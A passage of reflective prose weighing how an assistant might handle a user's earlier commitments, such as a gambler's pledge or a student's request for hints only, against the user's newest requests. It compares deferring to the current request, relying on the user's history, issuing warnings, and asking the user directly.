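People who think an assistant should follow the current request can still accept binding commitments if they count an instruction about future requests as a request too. The gambler's new message then conflicts with the gambler's own earlier instruction, not with an assistant's guess about what the gambler wants. They can still say that a current instruction should override an inferred preference, but they can't say that a person's newest words always best express what that person wants.

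Those who would give more weight to history can point out that the gambler's commitment is part of it. But they then have to stop treating frequency as a measure of what someone wants. The statistical case for using history is that it predicts behaviour, and years of betting predict another bet very well.

The warning view fits the student and the gambler, who may welcome a reminder of what they said earlier. But a lapse is often a return to past behaviour. If the gambler bet for years and then stopped for three weeks, those three weeks are the unusual period, so a system that used the earlier years as its baseline would issue its warning when the gambler quit. Drowsiness warnings avoid this problem because they are meant to compare drivers with themselves when alert. An assistant would likewise need a baseline that the user has endorsed.

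Asking users what they want remains useful, especially when they first make a commitment. But the answer doesn't necessarily settle the matter, because the user may be tempted to abandon the commitment when they answer. If the assistant asks "Do you still want only hints?" an hour before a deadline, a "no" may reflect little more than time pressure.
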